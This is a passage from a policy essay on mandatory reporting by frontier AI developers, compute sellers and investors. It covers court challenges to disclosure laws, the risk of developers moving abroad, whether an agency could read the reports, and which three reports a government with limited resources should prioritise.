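| *Zauderer* review | Some compelled commercial disclosures | The facts are uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome to disclose; most laws pass |

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 on March 4, 2026. He found that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare models. But he applied the intermediate test instead of the lenient one, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which does not appear to have ruled yet. In its brief in the case, presented in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues that transparency laws can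 break developers' control over information about their systems.

Confidentiality helps less here than it does with trade secrets. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that would have required online businesses to assess the risks their products posed to children. The state would have kept the assessments confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny because the law required businesses to give opinions about harmful content.

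Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts instead of judgments, and to connect disclosures to a product or its development. Most of the schedule fits that advice because it covers names, dates, amounts, chip-hours and test scores. Developers would not have to say how dangerous a model is. A New York or California risk assessment is easier to challenge on this point than a count of operations.

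The requirement to report on models for internal use is the hardest to defend in court. If Tarnbrook never sells its model, a court might decide that a report about it has too little to do with commerce to count as commercial speech. The government could reply that it has long required businesses to supply facts in confidence, in filings such as tax returns and Form PF. Congress should put the test plan requirement in a separate provision, so that a court could strike it down and leave the requirement to report compute figures in place.

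### Moves abroad and unread reports

A developer could threaten to leave the United States, but if its investors and chip suppliers were American, they would still have to report, so leaving would achieve little. A developer that relied on foreign money and Chinese chips could avoid reporting more easily. There seems to be no good evidence that any AI developer has moved because of a reporting rule alone, and the burden of reporting is small compared with the cost of moving staff and finding another large cluster. The risk of developers leaving would grow if governments later used the reports to restrict training.

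A more likely failure is that the agency cannot understand the reports it receives. New York and the FRONTIER Act both address this by charging developers for the cost of administration. The Senate's 2024 bill would have authorised $50 million for a new AI office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay. If 15 developers split a $50 million charge equally, each would pay about $3.3 million, or 2% of the price of one run of 10^26 operations.

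The work would also be manageable if software did the matching. Suppose that 15 developers each file six reports a year, and 40 compute sellers and 500 investors each file quarterly. That makes 2,250 reports a year, and staff would mostly read the ones that did not match. The number of investors is a guess, and if it turned out to be much higher, the Treasury could raise the $100 million trigger.

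### The case for requiring nothing new

Governments already have powers that they rarely use. The OFR can demand data from financial companies, Commerce could repeat its 2024 survey, and the foreign investment committee can review deals that were never reported to it. Anthropic published its accounts because it wanted to sell shares, and OpenAI may do the same in 2027. Several existing data collections have produced no known result. A sceptic could reasonably say that officials should use the powers they have before asking for more, especially since reports that nobody reads can give a false impression of oversight.

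This argument is strong for lenders, where the OFR could start immediately. It is weaker for training runs and for developers like Tarnbrook. A survey reaches only companies that officials already know about. A developer with rich private backers may never need to list its shares, and even a listing would not reveal the size of its training runs.

A government that does not intend to hire anyone to read the reports should require nothing new. Congress could guard against reports going unread by having the schedule expire after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. Each year, GAO would publish how many reports arrived, how many mismatches staff pursued and what decisions followed.

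### If a government could adopt only three items

A government with little money or political support should choose the report on planned training runs, the compute sellers' report on large customers and the developers' list of their owners.

The planned-run report is the only one of the ten that officials would receive before the model exists. It should include the safety tests, and the developer should have to update it when the run ends. The sellers' report makes it harder to lie about the size of a run, and it consists mostly of figures that cloud companies already put on their bills.

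A developer's list of owners should include each investor's special rights, since the developer signed the agreements and knows what they say. One report from each developer would then replace reports from hundreds of investors. Tarnbrook's report would reveal the state fund's direct stake and access to unreleased models, but not the $400 million in the SPV. A government mainly concerned about foreign influence could require developers to refuse money from any SPV that would not name its largest backers.

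The main drawback of leaving out lenders is that officials would still not know who had financed the data centre. But bank and insurance supervisors already see parts of that debt, and the OFR can request more data without a new law.
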